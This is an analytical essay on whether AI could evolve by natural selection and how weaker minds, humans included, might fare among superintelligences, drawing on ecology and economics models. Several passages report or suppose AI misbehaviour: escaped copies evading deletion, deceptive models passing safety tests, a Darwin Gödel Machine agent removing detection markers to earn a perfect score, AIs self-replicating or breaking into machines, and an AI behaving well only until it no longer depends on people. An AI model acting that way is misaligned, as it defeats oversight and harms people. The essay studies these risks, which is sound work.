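In April 2026 the dispute moved to PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, warns of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It describes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The paper cites decades of digital experiments, such as Tierra, in which even very simple replicators evolved cheating, parasitism and deception. It suggests that evolvable AI might amount to a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum considers that suggestion premature on present evidence.

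HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues against relying on domestication. Breeding has made farm animals easier to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. The paper adds that an organism doesn't have to be clever to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates much more intelligent hosts.

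Any imperfect attempt at control also selects for whatever evades it. Suppose a million AI copies escape onto the Internet. In each generation, every copy makes ten new ones and shuts down, and defenders then delete 99 percent of the new copies. The population shrinks tenfold per generation, so after six generations only about one copy is left. But if one of the original million had a quirk that let half of its descendants in each generation avoid deletion, its line would grow fivefold per generation and number about 15,600 on average after six. Nearly every surviving copy would then be resistant. Deleting every copy in the first generation would have prevented this, because none would have been left to reproduce.

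Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is not happening. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people choose the tests that determine which agents reproduce. Müller and colleagues argue that open-weight models look "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because so many users copy and modify them. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced dog breeds and medieval crop varieties, and that breeders' different tastes make it less likely that every lineage will converge on the same selfish type. As evidence that intelligence alone doesn't bring a desire to dominate, he points to chess programs, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

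The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves. Unlike an agent that can write software and use the Internet, it can't use its intelligence to resist anyone. Boudry's point about breeders is better, at least for now. It becomes much weaker when AIs start doing the breeding, because they may not prefer systems that are docile towards people.

PNAS published a shortened version of Boudry's essay as a comment. In July 2026, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Statistics support this, since a model that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Müller and colleagues also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves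 without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say that it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that farmers judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also denied that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring because of the deception, but misleading someone does not lead to more copies of a model in use. In his earlier essay, he had argued that developers retrain models that appear to deceive, so selection works against deception.

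That reply overlooks the tests that models must pass before release. Developers are more likely to release and build on a model that appears safe, so a deceptive model can benefit from passing. Retraining removes the deception that developers notice but may leave the rest. Boudry is more convincing when he says that today's models lack the fixed drives of evolved animals. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without any such evolutionary history, so a lack of evolved drives is not enough to make a system harmless.

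Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues think the possible harm justifies acting before anyone knows. Boudry objects that excessive precaution also harms people, such as those who died because governments suspended a COVID vaccine.

A breeder scenario might also turn into an ecosystem without any escape, through small steps that each seem reasonable to the people taking them. Developers in a race could let AI systems design and release new systems, manage investments, run companies and decide which other AIs to trust, because checking each step would slow them down. A few large, general models might be replaced by many specialised ones that learn from local data and control machines as well as software. These artificial life-forms could diversify very quickly, with nobody able to direct them from a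 central point. This is a conjecture about incentives, and developers could decide to delegate less.

### Evolution that directs itself

Lo and Zhao also used their model of search among variants to compare natural selection with learning. In each generation, every member of a lineage chooses one of two actions. Those whose choice suits the environment have the same number of offspring, and the others have none. Let p be the probability that the first action succeeds and f the share of the lineage that chooses it. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p, because a lineage that always made the same choice would die out the first time it was wrong. With any other f, its growth rate per generation falls by

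p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The growth a lineage loses equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment and the lineage's behaviour. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

If p rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6, a lineage that still chooses the first action 40 percent of the time grows about 8 percent less per generation than one that has adjusted. Lo and Zhao simulate how long a population takes to recover 99 percent of the lost growth when only one individual in 10,000 has adjusted at the start.

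| Type of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The adjusted lineage outgrows the other | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Members also learn, closing 10 percent of the gap per generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, members try a change that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, but they keep the best of ten changes | 3.9 |

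At one generation a day, Darwinian evolution would take almost five months and the most thorough search about four days. Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare, a problem that learning and search don't have. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations, and if nobody had it, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation.

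Learning speeds up long-run adaptation only if it is effective enough, which in this example means closing more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation. Below that rate, learning still removes much of the worse lineage's disadvantage, so the better lineage replaces it more slowly, and selection on fixed behaviour would eventually have produced better adaptation.

Speed is harmful when the minds aim at the wrong target. Suppose the test that guides their search rewards choosing the first action 70 percent of the time, when 60 percent is best. The minds will approach 70 percent as quickly as they would have approached 60, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Their test scores keep improving, but they permanently lose about 2 percent of growth per generation. If one in 10,000 individuals has the right behaviour, natural selection will eventually correct the error, but the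 advantage is so small that their lineage needs roughly 400 generations to make up half the population. If every mind relies on the same faulty test, there is no better lineage to take over.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Researchers wanted its agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers relied on to detect such claims.

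In the model, every attempted change moves towards the target, and the environment changes only once. But superintelligences would be adapting mostly to each other, so the best behaviour could change as fast as they approached it. The comparison of speeds is still a good reason to expect minds that can redesign themselves to do so. Selection would then act mainly on the results of their decisions. Lo and Zhao study mixed populations of humans and AIs in a separate model.

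### Could superintelligences refuse to evolve?

A superintelligence might prevent its lineage from evolving in directions it didn't want. Almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to pass that goal on to its successors, because successors with a different goal would do less to achieve it. It could also copy itself almost perfectly. According to Boudry and Friederich, cells make at most about one error per ten billion DNA letters copied, after proofreading and repair. A digital mind could calculate a 256-bit checksum, a short number that depends on its entire file, and discard any copy whose checksum differed. A random error would pass this check about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Such a lineage would have practically none of the variation that natural selection needs.

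This is a serious objection to the idea that digital minds must evolve as animals do, but it applies only within a lineage. Even if different superintelligences each preserved their goals perfectly, selection would still act on the differences between them. Suppose one lineage uses 5 percent of its resources to care for people, while another puts everything into growth and is otherwise identical. If the second starts with 1 percent of their combined resources, it will have half after about 90 generations, even though neither lineage has changed its goals.

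A lineage could avoid this by growing as fast as its rivals and caring for people later. Selection would then work mainly against goals that need resources now, such as feeding living people. Lineages can also preserve bad goals. One whose only goal was to make more copies of itself would have the same reason to protect that goal, and it would be a strong competitor from the start.

A lineage of exact copies would also stop learning, and rivals that kept improving would overtake it. To keep up, it would have to change its abilities without changing its goals. Nobody knows how to separate the two in present neural networks, where the same weights produce both. If each redesign had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the goals intact, they would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. Raising that to 99 percent would require that no more than about one redesign in 100,000 go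 wrong. A superintelligence might achieve this, but it would have to understand its successors extremely well, even those more intelligent than itself.

A lineage could also catch its mistakes. If one copy in a billion changed its goals and then multiplied 5 percent faster than the others, its descendants would need about 425 generations to make up half of the population. At one generation a day, the others would have more than a year to notice and delete them. If the descendants' numbers doubled relative to the others every generation, the others would have only about a month.

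Goal preservation therefore strongly limits evolution within a careful digital lineage, but only weakly limits competition between lineages. It limits evolution less among analog and biological minds, which can't copy themselves exactly, so their successors will vary even if none of them wants that.

### What computer viruses show

Boudry regards computer viruses as the closest existing analogue to feral AIs. The viruses replicate without permission and compete with defenders who try to remove them. Neither side has won permanently after decades. Boudry expects feral AIs to be a similar, manageable nuisance, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

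Computer viruses can spread faster than people can react. In January 2003 a program called Slammer doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds at first and infected most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within about ten minutes. But every copy was identical and stayed only in a computer's working memory, so administrators could remove it by restarting the machine and installing a repair that had existed for six months. Slammer had almost perfect heredity but no variation. Some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but they use methods that their programmers designed, and these changes don't add up to new abilities.

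The history of computer viruses is therefore good evidence that fast replication alone doesn't lead to open-ended evolution. But it is poor evidence about replicators that can find new security holes, write their own improvements and pass them on, because defenders have a large advantage over ordinary viruses, which can't think.

In a footnote, Boudry acknowledges one exception to the rule that competitors rarely wipe each other out. Early humans, a new and unusually intelligent species, helped drive many large animals to extinction. He answers that feral AIs, unlike those humans, would have to compete with domesticated AIs that could hunt them down. To do that, the domesticated AIs would have to be roughly as capable as the feral ones and remain loyal through the redesigns needed to keep up.

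## Could weaker or slower minds survive among stronger ones?

A world with superintelligences would also contain weaker or slower minds, which could include unenhanced humans, humans with implants or edited genes, emulations of human brains, and older AIs. These minds could disappear without anyone attacking them if stronger minds took the energy, land and matter they live on, much as a tall plant shades out a short one.

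### Competition for a shared supply

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard model of competition in the 1920s. A population grows quickly while it is small, slows as it fills the available room and stops at the largest number its surroundings can support. Members of a competing population take up some of the same room. If S and W are the numbers of a strong and a weak kind, then

dS/dt = r_S S [1 − (S + aW)/K_S]

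dW/dt = r_W W [1 − (W + bS)/K_W]

Here K is the number each kind could reach alone, and r is how fast it grows while rare. The coefficient a is the burden one weak member puts on the strong kind, relative to the burden from one of the strong kind's own members. The coefficient b is the burden one strong member puts on the weak kind, relative to the burden from one of the weak kind's own members.

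Suppose the strong kind could reach 1,000 members alone and the weak kind 100, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.05. Growth stops when S + 0.5W = 1,000 and W + 0.05S = 100, which gives about 974 strong members (S) and 51 weak ones (W). The weak kind loses about half its numbers but survives. If b rises to 0.09, only about 10 weak members remain. At 0.1 or above, the weak kind disappears, because 1,000 strong members then take up all the room that 100 weak ones need.

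In this model, growth rates do not affect final population sizes. If everything else is equal, a kind of mind that takes twenty years to reproduce ends up as numerous as one that takes an hour, so reproducing slowly does not by itself drive a kind extinct.

Progress by the strong kind can eliminate the weak kind. If the strong kind reaches 2,000 members by taking more of the shared supply, the weak kind can survive only if b is below 0.05, so a burden it used to tolerate now eliminates it. But if the strong kind reaches 2,000 because each member needs half as much, b also halves and the weak kind stays at 51.

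Arriving first might also help weaker minds survive. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) describes a case in which a full population of either kind would leave no room for the other, so the kind that starts out larger wins. For the weak kind to keep the strong one out in the example, each weak member would have to burden the strong kind more than ten times as much as a strong member does. People might manage that as long as they control the power stations and chip factories and can refuse to supply the machines.

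The burden can also be negative, so that strong members allow more weak ones to survive. With b = −0.05, the weak kind settles near 146, more than it could reach alone. The economist Anton Korinek found both possibilities in *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018), which models humans and machines that use the same scarce resources and both do useful work. In his model, the two compete when machine productivity is low, but machines become "symbiotic for humans" when it is higher. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) similarly predicts that mutual help makes coexistence easier, though its equations assume the help rather than explain it.

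High productivity isn't enough to support people if the machines consume what they produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that the resources AI agents use compete with human consumption unless the surplus grows fast enough to cover both. Official statistics might not show this, since a huge number of transactions by agents would raise measured output even while people got less.

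### Exclusion and the paradox of the plankton

If two kinds depend on the same limited resource in the same way, the one that can survive on less of it should eventually drive out the other. *The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection* (Balciunas, 2007) calls this principle of competitive exclusion the central law of ecology. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated it by growing two species of single-celled *Paramecium* on the same food until one died out.

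Dozens of plankton species can live in the same water on sunlight and the same few nutrients, which seems to break the rule that the strongest competitor displaces the rest. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed that they coexist because the seasons change before any species can finish displacing the others. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) specifies that conditions have to change over about the same length of time as exclusion would take. Chance also matters a great deal. In the paper's simulations, runs with identical settings ended in anything from exclusion within one season to coexistence for over a million generations.

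This explanation gives little reason to expect slow minds to survive among fast ones. If digital minds could displace people in ten years, an ice age would come far too late to interrupt them. Any such change would also have to favour people, as a solar storm might if it damaged power grids and chips but did not harm brains.

The ecologist Peter Chesson showed that changing conditions do not protect a weak competitor by themselves. Each kind has to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's, which usually means that they need different things or do well at different times. The more their needs overlap, the smaller the difference in competitive strength has to be. In the equations above, the overlap is

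ρ = √(ab)

and the strong kind's competitive advantage is (K_S/K_W) × √(b/a). When that advantage is above 1, the two coexist only if it is less than 1/ρ. In the first example, the overlap is 0.16, so the weak kind can tolerate an advantage of up to 6.3, and the actual advantage is 3.2. When b reaches 0.1, both figures are 4.5 and the weak kind is about to disappear.

A weaker kind of mind could coexist with a competitor that had an advantage of 1,000 only if their overlap were below 0.001. This advantage measures how strongly each kind holds down the other's numbers, not intelligence. But a superintelligence that wanted more resources would presumably be very good at getting them, so ecology alone would protect weaker minds only if they needed almost nothing it wanted.

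However, similar competitors can sometimes coexist. *Species competition* (2008) describes simulations in which competitors settled into tight clusters of nearly identical kinds, with wide gaps between the clusters. If minds behaved the same way, an AI slightly behind the leaders might last longer than a hybrid halfway between the leaders and ordinary people, but nobody has tested this.

### Do different materials mean different niches?

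Digital minds and humans could compete for land, because the same field can produce either food or electricity. At a good yield of eight tonnes per hectare, 300 square metres of wheat can feed one person for a year. Solar panels on the same plot in northern Europe would supply an average of about 6 kilowatts, enough to run eight H100 chips at full power. The owner will choose the use they prefer or let whoever pays more use the land.

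Korinek considers food and electricity equivalent in this respect. The Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports that he and the economist Joseph Stiglitz consider two scenarios. In one, wealthy people enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. In the other, autonomous machines surpass humans. Korinek warns that in either case the stronger group could take so many scarce resources that most unenhanced people would have too little to live on.

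The niches of machines and people would overlap less in outer space. Sunlight there is stronger and never blocked by clouds, which would suit machines, while people can hardly live there. But the first superintelligences would depend on factories on Earth, and separate resources would not prevent harmful side effects. For example, if machines on Earth generated sixty times as much power as humanity uses now, all from nuclear fusion, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 2 °C, which chips can tolerate more easily than crops can.

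Unenhanced humans have the most distinctive needs of the four weaker kinds. Enhanced humans need food as well as electricity and hardware. Emulations and older AIs need the same chips and power as the strongest digital minds, so they are the most exposed to competitive exclusion, even though they may be far more capable than people.

### Trade without a living wage

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or produce 1,000 designs, while a person can do only one of either. The machine gives up ten designs for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one. If the machine trades five designs for each of the person's reports, the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the machine saves five designs per report. The person has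 what is called a comparative advantage in writing reports. Such an advantage exists whenever the two parties differ in how much of one product they give up to make the other, however weak one of them is.

Gaining from trade does not guarantee a living wage. If a machine hour costs $1 and yields 100 reports, each report costs 1 cent, and nobody will pay a person more for an equally good one. A person who writes one report an hour would earn at most 10 cents for ten hours of work, when a day's food costs several dollars. That person could starve despite still gaining from trade, which lets them get up to ten designs for an hour's work instead of one.

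The result depends on the price of a machine hour. If machines were so scarce that an hour cost $2,000, the same person could earn up to $20. The economics writer Noah Smith relies on such scarcity when he argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at every task. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that Smith makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to run more AI could then be profitable. High prices also encourage companies to build more machines, which brings the price down towards the cost of making and running them.

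Wages could hold up if there were always some valuable work that machines couldn't do. People may also prefer a human nurse or musician, and Mohseni reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects people's care for each other to be a lasting advantage. But most of these customers would be human, and they would need a source of income to pay for such services. Machines bidding for land and energy would also raise the price of food.

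### Emulations at subsistence

Hanson's *The Age of Em* applies similar reasoning to minds that anyone can copy. Suppose an emulated worker earns $3 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Somebody can make $2 an hour by running another copy, so the number of workers grows until the wage is close to $1. This is a subsistence wage, barely enough to pay for hardware, power and cooling. Human wages have risen far above subsistence in rich countries partly because people take so long to raise, whereas the supply of emulated workers could double in an afternoon.

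Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. These copies would work most of the time, but their lives would not necessarily be miserable, because virtual luxuries are cheap. He thought such an economy might double about every month. At that pace, a $1,000 investment would grow to about $4 million in a year. People with savings could therefore retire in comfort, but those without any would have nothing to live on.

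According to Mohseni, Hanson argued in 2009 that humans could live on what they own as long as all parties accept the same law. If emulated workers ran a thousand times faster than people, that law would have to last 50,000 years of their time to cover a fifty-year human retirement. Hanson suggested that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, but that leaves open whether human savings would be safe afterward.

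Emulations would face the same problem as people if purpose-built AI became cheaper. If an AI did the same work for 10 cents an hour, an hour of an emulation's work would be worth only 10 cents, a tenth of its running cost. Older AIs are already in this position. If a new model does twice the work for the same electricity, an owner has little reason to keep running the old one.

Switching off a digital mind doesn't have to destroy it, though. A model with a trillion connections fits on an ordinary hard disk, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Unlike an unemployed person, who has to eat, a stored mind can stay inactive until conditions improve.

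### Would the strong buy anything at all?

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which strong agents might buy nothing from weak ones, although comparative advantage suggests they would buy at least something. A fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent spends a fixed fraction of its money on each seller. Each dollar it spends on a given seller brings it a fixed amount of utility. An agent's long-run benefit is its average money holdings multiplied by the utility it gets per dollar, so it has to consider whether the money it spends will come back to it.

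Suppose B spends all its money on A's products. If A spends nearly everything on its own products, it ends up with nearly all the money, but if it buys everything from B, each holds half. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile only if A gets at least twice as much utility per dollar from B's products as from its own. Cai and colleagues prove that two agents trade in equilibrium only if both can double their utility per dollar by doing so. Even then, an equilibrium without trade remains possible, because the first to buy would get none of its money back.

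An agent may therefore avoid the seller that gives it the most utility per dollar. In one example, a buyer gets 9.8 units of utility per dollar from one seller and only 1 from another, but the first seller spends just 1 percent of its money on the buyer's products, while the second spends half. The buyer does slightly better by spending everything on the second seller, because it then holds about 27 percent of all the money, compared with 3 percent if it spends everything on the first.

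The paper's title comes from a case with two superintelligences and two weak agents, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either superintelligence than from either weak agent. The superintelligences therefore never buy from the weak agents, and any dollar a weak agent spends on a superintelligence never returns to the weak agents. As a result, the weak agents buy only from each other or themselves, and in every equilibrium the superintelligences contribute nothing to their lives.

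This conclusion assumes fixed utility per dollar, so prices never adjust. In a real market, a weak seller could cut its prices until even a superintelligence would buy. The two groups would then trade again, but the weak might earn very little, as in the example of the 1-cent hour. The agents in the model also don't compete for land or energy. If people could keep their farms and power stations, an economy that didn't trade with superintelligences might leave them no worse off than they are today. It would be more dangerous if the strong bought nothing from people but still outbid them for land.

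### What people's cooperation is worth

Mohseni models this danger as a bargain over resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up no more for their cooperation than it gains from it. Suppose AI has made resources in human hands five times as productive, so that people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output without them, it will give up as much as 30 percent of the resources for their cooperation, so an agreement can give people the fifth they need. If it could produce 90 percent without them, it will give up at most 10 percent. People could then end up worse off than before AI existed, even under a peaceful agreement that both sides prefer to no agreement.

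People have more leverage if they can do damage. If they could destroy a further 15 percent of the AI's output, the AI would be willing to give up as much as 25 percent of the resources. But a fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI's output grows.

People also have leverage only if the AI can't replace them with other people. If several groups could supply the same labour or chips, they would undercut each other until each got no more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled a crucial input might do very well while everyone else fell behind.

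Mohseni assumes that AIs become less dependent on people as they become more capable, which is plausible but not certain. An AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone, in which case people would lose nothing if bargaining failed. An AI seems less likely to leave people alone if more resources would always help it achieve its goals.

### Rewarding the AIs that help

Even if many AI lineages depend on people, selection may not favour those that treat people well. Lo and Zhao (2026) show why in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Suppose one lineage spends resources on improving public health. The healthier population becomes better at repairing AIs after failures, but it repairs every lineage equally well. The helpful lineage therefore loses ground to competitors that get the same benefit without contributing. Selection favours helping only if people direct some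 of their support specifically to the AIs that help.

In the model, each copy of an AI either helps people, which costs it a fraction c of its normal reproduction, or uses everything to reproduce. With probability p in each generation, a failure such as a flaw in shared weights hits the whole lineage. People then repair a copy that helped with probability s and a copy that didn't with probability 1 − s. If people can repair h_H copies for each one they choose to support, and the lineage can itself restore h_A copies for each existing one, then the share of helpful copies that grows fastest in the long run is

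p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 1. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The others subtract the repairs that people waste on copies that didn't help, and the lineage's ability to repair itself.

Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of generations and helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 10 percent. If people judge perfectly and the lineage can't repair itself, the best share of helpful copies is 20 percent. With no helpful copies, the lineage would die out at its first failure, and with too many it would grow too slowly between failures. With the same reduction in reproduction, helping disappears if people judge correctly less than about 86 percent of the time. It also disappears once the lineage can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can, however well people judge.

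Rewards in normal times can do much more than repairs. If (2s − 1) × B is at least c, a lineage does best when every copy helps. Here s is the probability that people judge correctly, B is the reward, and c is the reproduction a copy loses by helping, with B and c measured as fractions of normal reproduction. If people judge correctly 90 percent of the time and helping reduces reproduction by 10 percent, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough.

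Some help may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that every AI copy that doesn't help people harms them, and that the help and the harm both grow with the number of AIs. If each unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful copy does good, and these effects have no limit, at least a third of copies must help. A lineage that does best when 20 percent of its copies help would then grow while the human population declined towards zero.

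Chance can decide the outcome when the numbers are close. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, humans reached lasting growth within ten generations in 52 percent of runs. Early failures among the AIs could help people by giving them time to increase their numbers and get better at repairing AIs. AIs that depended entirely on human repairs could not drive people to extinction, because they collapsed when people became scarce.

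Human support may not last either. Checking which AIs are helpful takes effort, and people who don't check can still benefit from the results. If everyone benefits equally, selection eventually removes the people who check. A public agency could fund the checking with taxes, but the model doesn't include such institutions.

Punishing copies that seem unhelpful can fail if the penalty is too small or too large. In an example where people misjudge 10 percent of copies, genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of a copy's reproduction. A smaller penalty isn't worth avoiding. If the penalty is larger, helpful copies that are misjudged lose so much that copies which only pretend to help do better.

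Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. The AIs in their model don't plan, whereas a superintelligence could foresee that people will repair helpful AIs, and so behave well only until it could repair itself. But the distinction between shared and targeted benefits doesn't depend on these details. It suggests that an AI company would have little commercial reason to benefit humanity in general unless its customers, investors or governments rewarded it for doing so.

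### Four ways to last

Weaker minds might survive because they are useful, need different resources or own something, or because stronger minds care about them. These protections would not be equally available to all four kinds.

| | Usefulness | Separate niche | Ownership | Others' values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced humans | Falls as machines take over their work | Partial: different food but shared land | They own nearly everything at the start | Depends on what AIs care about |
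| Enhanced humans | May last longer | Weaker, since they also need hardware | As for other humans, if the law treats them alike | May depend on whether others still see them as human |
| Emulations | Until AI does the same work for less | None while running | Uncertain: someone else may own them | May depend on whether others see them as people |
| Older AIs | Until a successor costs less | None while running | None at present | Owners may keep stored copies |

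Usefulness is the least reliable way for weaker minds to survive in the long run. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A horse could still pull a cart and still had a comparative advantage in something, but its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it. The number of horses has since roughly doubled, mostly because people enjoy riding. People who fear a similar decline might try to keep up by joining with machines.

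Ownership could support people long after their work had lost its value. If people kept only 0.1 percent of an economy that had grown ten-thousandfold, they would together have ten times today's income. Those who started with nothing would also need a share. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that under plausible conditions governments could compensate them through taxes that don't discourage production. But income that buys ten times as many machine-made goods might buy less land than before if machines compete for it.

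Animals sometimes respect ownership without any law. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, it is a stable rule to fight for what you hold and retreat from what others hold if an injury would harm an animal more than the prize would benefit it. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, suggest that competition between humans and AI could produce similar conventions for sharing resources. But such a rule works only if both sides risk serious injury, and a superintelligence might risk almost nothing by taking a farm from humans.

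Superintelligences might still protect human property because they need property rules among themselves and don't want to set a precedent for breaking them. History suggests that this protection is limited, since European settlers in North America enforced property rights strictly among themselves while taking land from Native nations. Property that people can't defend is safe only as long as someone stronger is willing to enforce the law. Human ownership would therefore depend on the superintelligences' values, or at least on humans losing influence slowly enough to arrange a binding commitment first.

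The more a stronger mind could achieve with the resources weaker minds need, such as land, the more it must value those minds to leave the resources to them. In Mohseni's model, an AI that needs nothing from people gives a weight between 0 and 1 to their welfare and the rest to its own goal. If people need a fifth of all resources, the weight must be at least 0.24 when the AI's capability, in arbitrary units, is 1, at least 0.76 when it is 10 and at least 0.97 when it is 100. If the AI also made people's resources more productive at the same rate, people would need less and less, and the minimum would stay at 0.24.

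Generous AIs would also have to survive competition from less generous ones. Mohseni calculates that if generous AIs leave 10 percent of their resources to people, AIs that leave nothing will spread unless they can expect to lose at least 10 percent through punishment.

Pets show that a weaker species can do well if others are willing to pay to keep it. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* points out that dogs evolved to fill a niche and that they meet a demand for companionship. There are several hundred million dogs in the world and only a few hundred thousand wolves. But people decide which dogs breed, where most of them live and often when they die.

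## Could humans and machines become parts of one individual?

People who expected to lose a competition with machines might try to join them instead. If a person and a machine could reproduce only together, neither would gain by displacing the other. A few times in evolution, living things that once reproduced independently have become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition.

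### How two microbes became one cell

All animals, plants and fungi consist of complex cells, which descend from a union of two microbes roughly two billion years ago. A bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but has a separate ancestry. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which provide most of a cell's energy. Richards, Eme and Archibald (2024) call the origin of complex cells one of the most difficult problems in biology, and the order of events remains uncertain. Still, the union shows that two organisms that once reproduced separately can become one.

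Partners that have become one individual reproduce together. Mitochondria, for example, multiply only inside cells, and nearly all complex cells would die without them. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, the transition to a new individual is complete when the original units can replicate only as part of the whole and natural selection acts on the whole.

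The partners also divide the work. The nucleus holds nearly all the genes and controls the cell, while the mitochondria turn food and oxygen into usable energy. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes of their own, and the nucleus carries the instructions for about 99 percent of the proteins they use.

Finally, the cell suppresses conflict between its parts. Suppose a new kind of mitochondrion copies itself fast enough to take over every cell it enters, but wastes energy, so couples with a carrier have 1.8 surviving offspring instead of 2. If children inherited mitochondria from both parents, each carrier would leave 1.8 carriers, and the harmful kind would spread. But in most animals, mitochondria come only from the mother. A carrier mother then leaves 0.9 carrier daughters on average, and her sons don't pass it on, so the harmful kind dies out. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*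 mentions other ways to align the parts' interests, including policing and bottlenecks. An animal goes through a bottleneck when it grows from a single fertilised egg, which leaves its cells with nearly identical genes and little to gain by competing.

An outside rule can make two partners reproduce together even if they begin in separate bodies. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put equal mixtures in 60 small wells. Every two days they picked 30 wells, used each to start two new ones and discarded the rest. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds, but when they picked the wells with the most even balance, both strains survived. Rainey expects bacteria under such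 a rule to evolve ways of keeping the balance themselves, which theoretical models support but the experiment did not show.

### From bacteria to people and AI

Rainey suggests that a law could do for people and AI what the experimenters did for the bacteria. It would require everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and require parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Children would inherit their parents' genes together with an AI shaped by their parents' lives, so selection would act on the person and the AI together. Rainey thinks copying from only one parent would probably work best, for the same reason as with mitochondria. He answers the objection that people have long passed on hammers by saying that a hammer can't learn from its user and respond in real time.

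In September 2025, Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, made a broader argument in PNAS. They predicted that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. As people rely on AI for memory and decisions, they may find it hard to manage without it. Eventually, humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

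But influence and dependence aren't enough to make an individual. People depend on wheat, breed it and have reorganised their lives around it, but people and wheat still reproduce separately. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reprints the opening of Rainey and Hochberg's article, in which they ask readers to imagine an AI that is spread across the world and does not replicate. A single worldwide union of humans and such an AI would have no offspring and no rivals of its own type, so natural selection could not act on it as a whole.

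### Three kinds of union

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, addresses this problem by asking what reproduces in each kind of union.

| Kind of union | What reproduces | Could it become a new individual? |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that guides human affairs | Only the people | No, it changes selection on humans |
| AI lineages that reproduce and form partnerships with people | People and AIs, increasingly in step | Yes |
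| AI that children inherit from their parents | Each person and AI as a pair | Yes |

Rainey places today's language models roughly in the first group. Such a system could favour people who work well with it, and institutions might even allow people to have children only if they used it. That would come close to a transition, but the system would still have no offspring.

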